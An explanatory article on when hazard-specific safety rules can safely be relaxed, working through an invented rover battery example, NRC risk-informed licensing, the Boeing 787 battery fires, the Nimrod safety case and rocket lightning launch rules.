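# When can hazard-specific safety rules be relaxed safely as understanding of hazards improves?

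## Hazard-specific rules, status checks and what changes when one replaces the other

A hazard-specific safety rule forbids or limits an operation, or requires special equipment for it, because of one named hazard. For example, rockets must stay on the pad when certain clouds are near, and twin-engine airliners must stay within a set flying time of an airport. Engineers tend to write such rules when they know that a hazard exists but not how often it occurs or how close to it they can safely operate. When better measurements become available, operators ask whether the rule can be relaxed.

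A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, defines it in much the same way, as quoted in an NDIA briefing. A relaxation is any change that permits something a safety rule forbade or drops something it required. Relaxations that replace one kind of protection with another are harder to judge than those that only change a number in the rule.

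### A rover that may not drive in the cold

In an invented example, the operators of a battery-powered rover on another planet may start a drive only if every cell in the battery reads between 0 and 30 °C. The rover's solar panels keep charging the battery during the drive, and charging a cold lithium-ion cell can ruin it. Lithium ions normally move into the graphite of one electrode during charging, but when the cell is cold or charges fast, some of them form metal on the graphite's surface instead, a process called lithium plating. According to *Mechanistic Understanding of Lithium-Ion Adsorption, Intercalation, and Plating during Charging*, the metal can grow into dendrites (fine branches) that short-circuit the cell and lead to thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature.

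The rover's engineers now propose to delete the temperature band. Before each drive, the operators would check only whether the battery management system, the electronics that monitor the cells, reports a healthy status. This is a subsystem-status check, which permits operation if a given piece of equipment is working.

Replacing the temperature band with a status check has some merit, because a working battery control board can keep the cells warm. A NASA presentation on the Mars Exploration Rovers lists the board's functions as switching on the heaters, balancing the cells, preventing overcharge and over-discharge, and continuing to run when the flight computer is off. But unlike the temperature band, the status check covers the state of the board rather than the state of the cells. It protects the rover only to the extent that a working board controls the hazard and its health report is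 true.

Operators mostly use both hazard-specific rules and status checks. West, Smart and Herman (2021) report in *Battery System Design, Testing, and Operation for the Mars Perseverance Rover* that the rover's battery has an operating range of −20 to +30 °C. The Ingenuity helicopter's battery had a narrower range, 10 to 25 °C, for the heavy discharge of flight. Perseverance's operators also check several status figures every Martian day. For example, the charge must not fall below 40%, and the cell voltages must be within 150 millivolts of one another.

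According to *Technical specifications* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, US reactor licences also contain both kinds of requirement. "Safety limits" apply to process variables that affect the barriers around the radioactive material. "Limiting conditions for operation" mostly set the minimum that the plant's safety equipment must be able to do. An operator who exceeds a safety limit must shut the reactor down and may not restart it without the regulator's permission. An operator who does not meet a limiting condition must either shut down or take a remedial action that the licence allows. The regulation also requires tests, calibrations and inspections to check that equipment works. A letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, adds that its standard specifications generally require all the redundant components of a safety system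 to be operable, so that a single failure does not remove the protection.

### Three kinds of relaxation

**Moving a limit** changes the number in a rule but keeps the rule's form. The Mars rovers are a real case similar to the invented one. The battery requirements for Spirit and Opportunity, which reached Mars in 2004, allowed charging only between 0 and 25 °C. *Operation of Lithium-Ion Batteries in the Extreme Environments of Mars* (Herman and Smart, 2021) reports that the chemistry could charge at much lower temperatures. At −30 °C, an 8 amp-hour cell took in 7.76 amp-hours on a slow charge and 7.62 at five times the current. Perseverance's battery uses the same electrolyte with newer electrodes, and its requirements permit charging down to −20 °C. Engineers qualified the battery down to −30 °C, 10 °C below the permitted limit.

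Those ten degrees are part of the safety margin, the distance between the limit a rule sets and the point at which harm begins. The margin can shrink even if the limit doesn't change. In *Lithium-Ion Battery Safety Evaluation by Quantifying Lithium Plating Degree*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced controlled amounts of plating by building cells with too little graphite and overcharging them. Cells with more plating began to heat themselves at lower temperatures. The researchers acknowledge that deposits formed in the cold, rather than by overcharging, may look different. Still, a margin measured on fresh cells may not hold for a battery that has been through several winters.

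**Changing the proxy** is a different move. A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the hazard. The rover's rule uses temperature, but the hazard is metal plating on the graphite, which a thermometer can't detect. Liu and colleagues use a proxy closer to the hazard. They measure the pressure a cell exerts as it swells and shrinks during a calibration cycle, use it to estimate a plating index, and sort cells into three safety grades with boundaries at 20% and 30%. In commercial 12 amp-hour cells, the predicted grades agreed well with how the cells behaved in thermal runaway. A rover with such a gauge could drive on many cold mornings when the temperature rule forbids it. But the index is based on lost capacity, and batteries also lose capacity for reasons other than plating. Liu and colleagues could attribute the loss mainly to plating because they controlled the conditions.

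**Replacing or removing the rule** is the largest change. Removing it lets the operator proceed without any test of the hazard, so the case for removal must be that the hazard has gone or can no longer do harm. For the rover, that might mean using cells whose chemistry cannot plate. Replacing the rule means relying on something else for protection. The proposal to trust the management system's health report is a replacement, even if its proponents describe it as a simpler way of applying the old rule.

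### Why rules start out wide, and what the width costs

In *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), the NRC explained that its early regulators knew their knowledge had gaps and tried to cover them with prescriptive and "what was hoped to be" conservative requirements. Because they could only hope the requirements were conservative, a rule from that period may be far too strict in one place and too lax in another. In the same policy statement, the NRC expects better analysis to support new requirements as well as the removal of unnecessary ones.

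It still makes sense to start with a wide margin, because a needless wait delays the rover's operators by only a day, whereas a burnt battery ends the mission. A single limit for every cell also has to be cautious, because it must suit the worst cell in the worst state. *A review of improvements on electric vehicle battery* notes that the temperature below which plating becomes likely varies with the type of cell, its age and the charging rate, and that some researchers have found plating at temperatures not far below 25 °C.

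Requiring the rover to stay inside a band prevents some drives that would have been safe. Suppose that on 100 mornings the rover's cells lie outside the band 30 times, and that on only one of those 30 mornings would driving have met the hazard. Then 29 of the 30 stops are false alarms. Keeping inside a band also takes energy and equipment. Herman and Smart report that Spirit's heaters held its batteries above −18 °C, but only by switching on and off many times. The electric-vehicle review reports that fast chargers that reach 93% efficiency at 25 °C can drop to 39% at −25 °C, because battery management systems cut the charging power in the cold. For space agencies, the rules delay launches. The NRC adds that unnecessary requirements increase plant operators' workload, and it wants to focus its own attention and resources on matters of real safety significance. Inspectors who spend hours on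 a harmless condition have less time for dangerous ones.

### What the swap does to the risk

Whether the rover's engineers should get their way depends on a few numbers. Under the old rule,

risk per planned drive = p × m × h

where p is the chance that the drive would meet the hazard, m the chance that the rule misses it, and h the chance of harm when nothing else protects the battery. The rule misses when the proxy misleads. A sensor on the outside of a cell may read 2 °C while one corner inside is well below freezing, and *Review of State-of-the-Art Degradation Models for Lithium-Ion Batteries* describes models in which temperature differences alone cause local plating although the average voltage looks safe.

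Under the status check,

risk per planned drive = p × [(1 − q) × h1 + q × h]

where h1 is the chance of harm when the hazard is present and the management system is working. The chance that the system has failed and still reports healthy is q. It is not the failure rate: if the system is down on one drive in 50 and its self-test overlooks half of those failures, q is 0.01. (The formula overstates the risk very slightly, because its first term also counts drives that the operators cancel after the system reports a fault.) Probabilistic assessments of reactors have the same build, according to the NRC's policy statement: analysts estimate how often a dangerous event begins, then how reliably the protective systems deal with it.

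If p is 0.01, m is 0.05 and h is 0.1, the old rule gives 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.1, or 5 losses in 100,000 planned drives. With q at 0.01 and h1 at 0.001, the new check gives about 2 in 100,000, and the rover can drive on cold mornings again. If h1 is really 0.01, the new check gives about 11 in 100,000, more than twice the old rule's rate.

| Protection | q | h1 | Losses per 100,000 planned drives |
|---|---|---|---|
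| Temperature band | – | – | 5 |
| Status check | 0.01 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Status check, weaker control of the hazard | 0.01 | 0.01 | 11 |
| Status check, less honest health report | 0.05 | 0.001 | 6 |

When q is 0.01, the break-even value of h1 is about 0.004, so a working management system must cut the chance of harm roughly 25-fold before the swap improves safety. Once q is as large as m, no management system is good enough, because the undetected failures alone bring the risk back to the old level.

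This comparison favours the check by assuming that p stays the same and that the old rule worked alone. If the operators use their new freedom to schedule drives at dawn and p triples, the risk under the check rises from 2 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. If the rover carried the same management system all along, that system also protected drives that the temperature band wrongly allowed. The old risk was then about 0.1 in 100,000 instead of 5, provided the two fail independently, and deleting the band multiplies it by 20.

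Engineers call such an arrangement defence in depth. It uses several independent protections so that the failure of one does not cause harm. Their independence also needs checking. If the management system reads the same temperature sensors as the old rule, one bad batch of sensors makes both fail, which is called a common-cause failure. A fair comparison sets the status check against everything that protected the rover before. A proposal that credits the equipment only after the change makes the old rule look worse than it was.

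### Where q and h1 come from

Both numbers are hard to get for batteries. In its coverage of a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Flight Safety Foundation cites battery experts who say that a monitoring system cannot easily detect the conditions inside a cell that lead to an internal short circuit. One reason, according to *Efficient Fault Diagnosis in Lithium-Ion Battery Packs* (2025), is that current methods rely on short-term sensor readings and overlook how a cell behaves over long periods. A health report that is correct about the electronics can therefore still be wrong about the cells.

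A test of q has to include faults that are hard to detect. *A Model-Free Detection Method for Internal Short Circuits in Single Lithium-ion Cells* (2025) simulated short circuits by connecting resistors to a car battery. One was timed to coincide with a peak in charging, where it caused only a slight, brief drop in voltage. The paper also tested an extra 50-amp pulse with no short circuit, to see whether the detector would raise a false alarm. Both trials are necessary, since a detector that never misses a fault may be so sensitive that it often stops the rover unnecessarily. Supporting equipment can also fail. Utility Dive reports on a study of 81 failures in grid batteries, most of which came from components other than the cells and modules.

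The Boeing 787 offers a warning for h1. Certifying the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries required an estimate of how often a cell would fail dangerously with the protective electronics installed. Replacing a temperature rule with a status check requires the same kind of estimate, although no such replacement took place on the 787. Boeing estimated that a cell would vent, or burst open, about once in 10 million flight hours. *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (NTSB, 2014) reports that two batteries vented in January 2013, when the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours. That rate is nearly 400 times Boeing's estimate. Two events are too few to establish a reliable rate, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large.

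The NTSB found that the battery's maker had not tested it under the most severe conditions possible in service, and that the battery it tested differed from the one that flew. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014) reports that the development test left out the ground wire that was attached to the battery's case on the aircraft. When engineers drove a nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, the battery went into thermal runaway only if the wire was present. The safety assessment left out internal short circuits because of the development test's result. The Board never established what caused the short circuit in flight. It considered overnight cold a possible contributor, because all three incidents it knew of, including one a year later, happened in January.

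Protective electronics can also work as designed and still not control the hazard. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Raps Some Knuckles with Boeing Battery-Fire Report* gives one possible cause of the Boston fire as temperature spikes that a poorly designed battery management system allowed. A status check would not catch a design fault like this, because the equipment is in working order.

The rover's engineers therefore have to establish h1 and q by testing across the whole operating domain, the set of conditions in which the rover is approved to operate. An average over mild days is not enough, because both numbers matter only when the hazard is present, and cold may well disable the electronics at the same time as it endangers the cells. The safety case, the structured argument that the rover is safe enough for its stated use, should include a statistical calculation of how many trials are needed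 to bound numbers this small. The rover's own driving record will add little evidence, because while the temperature band was in force, the operators kept the rover parked on almost all the mornings that would have shown whether the management system could handle the cold.

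## The argument, evidence and review a relaxation needs

Engineers who want to relax a safety rule often present their reasons in a safety case. Britain did much to spread the practice, and began to require a safety case from the operator of every offshore installation after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain in the safety case why its own arrangement is safe, whereas under a detailed rule it only has to comply with what the regulator has already decided is safe.

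A safety case consists of claims, evidence and argument. Claims are statements that are true or false, such as "a working management system keeps every cell warm enough to charge". Evidence includes test results, calculations and operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims, and authors often leave it out. A report on 500 tests of cold battery cells supports a claim about the rover only if someone explains why those cells, at those temperatures, behave like the rover's.

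Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly and colleagues at the University of York developed in the 1990s, represents the argument as a diagram. Rectangles hold the claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the authors' reasons for splitting a goal into smaller ones. Circles at the bottom hold the evidence, and side boxes hold context and assumptions. A small diamond marks a goal that the authors have not yet supported. A reviewer can trace the lines upwards from any circle to see which claims would lose support if that evidence were wrong.

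### A safety case for retiring the rover's temperature rule

The top goal for the rover might read, "The rover can start a drive safely at any temperature that occurs at its landing site, provided that the battery management system reports a healthy status." The context boxes would give the battery's design and maximum age and the charging current, and would define "safely", for example as at most 2 battery losses in 100,000 planned drives. The strategy is to list everything that must be true before the status check can replace the temperature band.

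| Sub-claim | Evidence the engineers might offer |
|---|---|
| The engineers understand how cold damages the cells | Plating experiments, and cells cut open after charging in the cold |
| The tests cover the operating domain | Chamber tests at every site temperature, charging rate and battery age |
| A working management system controls the hazard | Cold trials in which the heaters keep all the cells warm enough |
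| A healthy status means that the system is working | Trials in which engineers plant faults and see whether the system reports them |
| No other rule relied on the temperature band | A search of the flight rules and design records |
| A reinstatement condition exists | A written trigger and a named person who must act on it |

Each of these sub-claims has at least one defeater, a specific reason it might be false. An obvious defeater for the claim to understand the mechanism is that lithium plating explains only one of the band's two limits. It explains why the rover must not drive when its cells are below 0 °C, but not why it must not drive when they are above 30 °C. If the engineers delete the whole band because of a plating study, they also remove a protection against heat that they never examined.

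The tests may cover the right temperatures but use a battery that differs from the one in service. The Boeing 787's development test, for example, was missing the ground wire. The NRC addresses a similar problem in a rule it finalised in October 2026, which lets companies reuse test data from government demonstration reactors. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, applicants must identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The rover's engineers could list the same kinds of differences between their test battery and the one on the planet.

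A working management system might still fail to control the hazard because its heaters draw on the battery they protect. After a long, cold night, the charge is low when the heaters need the most power, so the board may have to ration it. Trials that start with a full battery would miss this. The claim about the status signal fails if a temperature sensor comes loose from its cell and rests against a heater, because the board then signals normal operation even if the cell is too cold.

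To show that no other rule relied on the band, the engineers need records of why their predecessors made each decision. Suppose the wheel team chose a grease that stiffens at −10 °C, knowing that the rover never drove in the cold. No flight rule mentions the grease, because the battery rule made one unnecessary. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Nancy Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, warns that safe designs frequently become unsafe when later changes violate the assumptions of the original hazard analysis. Leveson recommends recording those assumptions, and the reasons for each design decision, in the specification, where engineers planning a change will find them. Without these records, engineers may have to redo the old analysis at great expense to find out whether a change is safe.

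A reinstatement condition is an observation, chosen in advance, that requires the operators to tighten a relaxed rule again. For the rover, it might be a 3% loss of capacity between two monthly calibrations. That warning may come too late, since a dendrite could short-circuit a cell before the capacity falls that far. A better trigger would be a harmless precursor, such as any morning when the board reports a healthy status but a separate thermometer shows a cell below its charging limit.

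### A case that assumed its conclusion

The best-known criticism of safety cases arose from the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, in September 2006. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

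Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find the danger before it killed anyone. Its writers assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but its customer believed the task was complete. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, for leaving out the people who operate the equipment, and for becoming self-fulfilling prophecies. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that their writers would look for risks instead of trying to prove safety.

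This criticism applies especially to relaxations, because the people who propose one already want it approved. The rover's operators are tired of waiting for warm mornings, and they can easily fill every circle in a GSN diagram with evidence that supports relaxing the rule.

One safeguard is to have an independent reviewer, with no stake in the answer, try to break the case for relaxing a rule. Leveson's chapter supports giving this work to people, because she expects expert reviewers, more than automated tools or formal proofs, to find most safety-related errors in specifications. But QinetiQ was the independent adviser for the Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave found that it had not done the job properly. Reviewers need the time and technical knowledge to check the evidence, and the power to withhold approval.

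Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose a second remedy in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which is to write the defeaters into the case, next to the claims they threaten, and keep them there with their answers. Authors can answer a defeater with new evidence, a design change or a narrower claim. For the loose thermometer, the rover's engineers might add a second sensor, or allow cold drives only when the air is above −30 °C. Authors record any remaining doubt as a residual risk, which a named person has to accept. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case finished when no credible doubt remains that would change the decision.

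Writing down defeaters makes it harder to leave 40% of the hazards open without anyone noticing. It doesn't help with defeaters nobody has thought of, and authors who want approval can pad the list with doubts that are easy to answer. Reviewers should therefore write some of the defeaters themselves.

### How much testing is enough

Two of the rover's sub-claims depend on small numbers: h1, the chance of harm despite a working management system, and q, the chance of a failure that the system doesn't report. Suppose that the engineers run n trials and none of them fails. If the true chance of failure on each trial is f, the chance of such a clean record is

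(1 − f)^n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability f is the value at which the chance of that result is 5%. If f were any larger, more than 95% of such test programmes would produce at least one failure. The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. One failure during the trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

| Failure chance to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
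|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 250 | 750 | 1,190 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 |

The break-even value of h1 was about 0.004, or 1 in 250. Engineers therefore need about 750 clean trials with the hazard present just to show that the swap does no harm, and 3,000 to support the hoped-for value of 0.001. If the hazard occurs on one planned drive in 100, the rover would need 300,000 drives to collect 3,000 such trials, so engineers have to run the trials in a cold chamber on Earth. The trials also have to be independent of one another. Charging the same cell 3,000 times gives little evidence about other cells from the production line.

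Engineers can bound q with far fewer trials if they already know how often the system is down. If it is down on 2% of drives, the figure used earlier, the self-test must detect more than half of the failures to keep q below 0.01. Five planted faults, all detected, are enough to show that with 95% confidence. Showing that q is below 0.001 with the same confidence takes 59 planted faults, all detected. These trials are enough only if the planted faults resemble the ones that occur in service and the 2% figure is correct in the cold.

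Testing alone takes too long to show that a failure is very rare. Boeing estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. Supporting that estimate by testing would have taken 30 million hours without venting, or about 3,400 years with one battery. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made the same point about flight-control software in a 1993 paper on "the infeasibility of quantifying" its reliability. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show that by testing, 1,000 copies of a system would have to run day and night for more than 300 years without a failure. Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of having several teams write the same program and multiplying the versions' failure rates together. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, and showing that takes as much testing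 as showing the low failure rate directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year by a different route. If an observer has no firm opinion at first about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of surviving another t hours. This makes the Nimrod's 30 years of service less reassuring. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that other evidence, such as a simple design, a mathematical proof or a good record with similar products, can add confidence, but they doubted that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

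Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues formalised in 2011, is a way to count that other evidence without exaggerating it. Ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a full probability distribution over the possible failure rates, which few engineers could defend. The conservative version needs only one statement that they can defend. For example, the rover's engineers might be 90% sure, from the design alone, that h1 is no more than 1 in 10,000. The method then assumes the most pessimistic distribution consistent with that statement. It puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where it is hardest for testing to distinguish an unacceptable system from an acceptable one.

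From that starting point, about 830 clean trials would make the engineers 95% confident that h1 is below 1 in 1,000, whereas the simple bound requires 3,000. If they were only 50% sure at the start, they would need about 3,270 trials, so a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. The method also can't correct for overconfidence, such as Boeing's in its estimate for the 787 battery. The safety case therefore needs a separate argument for the engineers' initial 90% confidence, with its own defeaters.

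### The NRC's test for changes to a reactor's licence

Reactor regulators can't wait for test results either. To show by experience alone that a reactor design suffers core damage (significant melting of its fuel) less than once in 10,000 years, operators would need 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The NRC instead uses probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the frequency from the failure rates of many components, and adds requirements that don't depend on the calculation. NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes its method for judging changes. The guide is not binding, but the NRC's staff will accept the approach it describes.

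The guide has five principles:

- The change meets current regulations, unless the operator is explicitly asking for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the NRC's safety goals.
- The operator monitors the effect of the change.

The numerical limits are part of the principle about small increases. They apply to core-damage frequency, and limits one-tenth as high apply to the frequency of a large early release, which is an escape of radioactive material before people nearby can be protected.

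| Added core-damage frequency per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers it without requiring a calculation of the total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider it |

The NRC describes these boundaries as indicative and reviews a request more closely as its result approaches one of them. It also expects operators to track the cumulative effect of their changes, since small increases in risk can add up to a large one. An operator that bundles several changes together may not use improvements against very unlikely events to offset extra risk from fairly likely ones. The NRC rejected a more generous policy, which would have let operators drop every measure not needed for adequate protection, because of the uncertainties and because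 new safety issues keep emerging even in a mature industry.

Several of these requirements would change the argument about the rover. Operators must consider the original reasons for each requirement they want to change, which would have revealed that the 30 °C limit was unexplained. The risk assessment must describe the plant as built and operated, including voluntary precautions. The rover's engineers would therefore have to count the management system on both sides of the comparison, and the swap would then show an increase in risk instead of an improvement.

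On defence in depth, the NRC prefers engineered systems to procedures. This favours the proposal, which would rely on the management system, an engineered system, rather than the temperature band, a procedure. But the guide also tells operators to preserve redundancy and independence, and the rover would go from two protections to one. The NRC insists on both even when the calculated risk is low, because layers of defence also guard against unforeseen failures, which the calculation leaves out.

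### Running a reactor with a safety system out of service

The NRC has used these principles to relax a status rule. Many reactor safety systems have two "trains", duplicate sets of equipment that can each do the whole job. If one train is out of service, the licence requires the operator to repair it within a fixed time, such as seven days, or shut down the reactor. The time limit is the same whether or not other equipment is also under repair.

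The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US industry's trade association, proposed calculating the time from the state of the plant. Its guide, NEI 06-09, won the NRC staff's approval with conditions in 2007. The calculation uses a simple relation, which EPRI's *CRM Tutorial* (2026) gives as core-damage probability equals core-damage frequency multiplied by time. (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute.) Each outage gets a budget of added probability:

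allowed time = budget ÷ (frequency during the outage − normal frequency)

NRC's *Final Revised Model Safety Evaluation*, the template its staff use to approve such programmes, confirms that the budget under NEI 06-09 is 1 in 100,000. Suppose an outage raises core-damage frequency from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year. The added frequency is 9 in 100,000 per year, so the budget lasts a ninth of a year, or about 41 days. But the programme has a fixed cap of 30 days regardless of the calculation, and by then the plant has used about three-quarters of its budget.

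The cap limits the damage if the risk model is wrong, and so do the programme's other limits. Operators must take extra precautions, such as postponing other risky work, once they expect to use a tenth of the budget, which takes four days in this example. They may not voluntarily enter a state in which core-damage frequency exceeds 1 in 1,000 per year. If both trains are out and the system can no longer do its job, they may not use the calculation. If something else breaks, they must recalculate the allowed time within 12 hours, or within the licence's fixed time if that is shorter. If a second failure on day 20 raised the frequency to 5 in 10,000 per year, the rest of the budget would last less than four days.

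When a pump fails unexpectedly, the identical pump in the other train may have the same defect, and the operator may not know for days whether it does. In comments on a 2005 draft of the guide, NRC staff insisted that the calculation allow for such common-cause failures. Under the programme the NRC now approves, an operator who has not ruled out a shared cause by the end of the original repair time must either include the higher risk in the calculation or take extra measures to protect the remaining equipment.

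The NRC also requires operators to periodically assess the total risk they have added across the programme by running beyond the original fixed times, and to keep it below 1 in 100,000 per year. Two 30-day outages like the one above, each with an original limit of seven days, would together exceed this limit in a single year, even though each could comply with the rules for individual outages.

The NRC has also had to correct its own review process. In 2016 its staff suspended approval of the industry's standard application for these programmes, after plant-by-plant reviews raised concerns about it. A revised version followed in 2018.

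### Who may approve a change

A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, lets reactor operators make many changes to the plant or its procedures without prior approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), if each change passes a series of tests. The change must not alter the technical specifications, the part of the licence that contains the safety limits and the limiting conditions for operation. It must not cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of accidents that the plant's safety analysis covers, or in the likelihood or consequences of equipment malfunctions. It must not create the possibility of a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result, and it must not exceed or alter the design limits for the barriers around the radioactive material. The operator must also not depart from the calculation methods used in the safety analysis. A change that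 fails any of these tests needs a licence amendment first. For changes that pass, the operator keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

If the rover were a reactor, its engineers could probably replace a heater with an equivalent model without prior approval. They would need approval to delete the temperature band, because it would be in the technical specifications. Limits on repair time are also in the technical specifications, so a reactor operator needs an amendment to adopt the calculated ones. After that, the operator calculates each limit itself, using methods the NRC has accepted. The NRC can therefore review the method thoroughly once, rather than rush a review each time a pump breaks.

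The line between changes that need prior NRC review and those that don't may soon move. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a large revision of its reactor rules, which its chairman said in the announcement would remove "unnecessary conservatism". The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* says operators could use calculated risk to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in risk. They could also change some calculation methods without the review required today, if they adopt an acceptable programme for checking those methods. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC aims to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. If the proposal takes effect, errors in an operator's risk model will matter more, because for some changes no outside reviewer will see the model's results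 before the operator acts on them.

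## Lightning rules for rocket launches

Launch teams in the United States must check the weather against a set of rules called the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria before launching a rocket. Most of the rules specify how far the rocket must stay from a certain kind of cloud, and for how long. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, report that the rules had led teams at Cape Canaveral in Florida to call off nearly 5% of launches and delay 35%. Each cancelled attempt cost between $150,000 and more than $1 million. Since the early 1990s, scientists have measured the electric fields inside the clouds to find out which of these delays were unnecessary.

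### How a rocket triggers lightning

Lightning begins where the electric field becomes strong enough to break down the air's insulation. In fine weather the field near the ground is only a few hundred volts per metre. The field grows much stronger in clouds that contain both ice and supercooled water, because colliding ice particles separate positive charge from negative.

A rocket and its hot exhaust both conduct electricity, so they act like one very long wire. When they enter the field of a charged cloud, charge gathers at the ends of this wire and strengthens the field there. Roeder and McNamara put the increase at more than a hundredfold, so a rocket can trigger lightning in a field about a hundredth as strong as natural lightning requires. *The 2009 Update To The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, by McNamara, Roeder and Merceret, says that the discharge tends to hit the rocket's nose,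 travel along or into its body and follow the exhaust to the ground.

The hazard is therefore a strong field, which can exist in a cloud that has never produced a flash. Charge can also outlast the storm that made it, both in anvil clouds (the flat sheets that spread from the top of a thunderstorm) and in debris clouds (the remains of a decayed storm). Counts of cancelled launches from before 1998 show that the hazard depends little on thunderstorms. The lightning rules stopped 4.7% of launches at Cape Canaveral, which has some of the most frequent thunderstorms in the country, and 5.4% at Vandenberg in California, which has some of the least frequent.

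Engineers could in principle build rockets to withstand a lightning strike, but *Rationales for the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* (Willett, Merceret and colleagues, 2016) explains that the extra weight and cost would be too great for most spacecraft. Launch teams can therefore only avoid the clouds. No onboard equipment could replace the lightning rules, as the battery management system might replace rules for the rover. Relaxing the lightning rules has instead meant moving limits and finding better proxies for the electric field.

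### The loss of Atlas/Centaur-67

Until 1969, launch teams only had to keep rockets out of thunderstorms and the towering clouds that produce them. Then lightning struck Apollo 12 twice as it climbed. The crew completed the mission, and NASA afterward wrote its first rules for clouds where a rocket might trigger lightning.

On 26 March 1987 a weather front brought widespread rain to Cape Canaveral, with no sign of natural lightning nearby. To apply one of the rules, the launch weather team needed to know how thick and how cold the cloud layers were along the flight path of the Atlas/Centaur-67 rocket. It lacked the radar data and aircraft reports that would have settled the question, so it tried to estimate both quantities from balloon data, which required several risky assumptions. The team approved the launch because the result did not prove that it would break the rule.

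The rocket triggered a lightning strike soon after take-off. The strike disrupted the guidance electronics, which sent a false steering command. The rocket turned sideways and began to break up. Safety officers then destroyed it by radio so that the debris would fall clear of populated areas.

Willett and colleagues call the team's approach "Prove It's Dangerous", meaning that a launch may go ahead unless the data show that it would break a rule. Fourteen months earlier, managers had put the same burden of proof on the engineers who opposed launching the Space Shuttle Challenger. Under this approach, a team is freer to launch when it knows less. The rules now take the opposite approach, "Prove It's Safe", which allows a launch only if the operator has clear and convincing evidence that it breaks none of the rules.

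The 1987 rules had serious faults, but Willett and colleagues blame the accident more on poor training and on how the team applied the rules. The team would not have approved the launch if it had applied even those rules rigorously. It also had readings from field mills, ground sensors that measure the electric field. The rule on such readings did not strictly apply to this rocket, but a team that took the readings seriously would have stopped the countdown. The chance that a rule misses its hazard, m in the rover's risk formula, therefore has to include the chance that people misapply the rule, which cloud research will not reduce.

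"Prove It's Safe" also applies to how operators use their instruments. An operator who uses field mills to qualify for an exception must also accept their readings when those rule out a launch, and may not switch the mills off to avoid a problem. The rule on ground-level fields does not apply at launch sites without field mills, so installing them could prevent some launches. The exceptions make up for this, because only operators with the instruments can use them.

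After the accident, several working groups submitted competing recommendations. NASA and the Air Force's 45th Weather Squadron, which forecasts for Cape Canaveral, set up a committee of scientists to sort them out. It became the Lightning Advisory Panel, whose members come from universities, government laboratories and the Aerospace Corporation. The panel recommends changes to the rules and publishes its reasons for each one, but it could not always find a reason for the rules it inherited. A 1988 report on the accident had set a distance of 5 nautical miles and a wait of 15 minutes for readings of the ground-level electric field, without explaining either number. The panel kept both because they were consistent with what it knew, although no experiment had tested them.

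### Measuring the fields inside clouds

Between 1990 and 1992 NASA sponsored flights by aircraft that carried field mills through clouds near the Cape. The most important result was a looser rule for cumulus, the heaped clouds that can grow into thunderstorms. The old rule kept rockets out of any cumulus cloud whose top was colder than +5 °C. The new one allowed flight through clouds with tops as cold as −5 °C, and so through taller clouds. The version in force in 2006 allowed this only if the cloud was not producing rain or snow and field mills below it had given low readings for 15 minutes.

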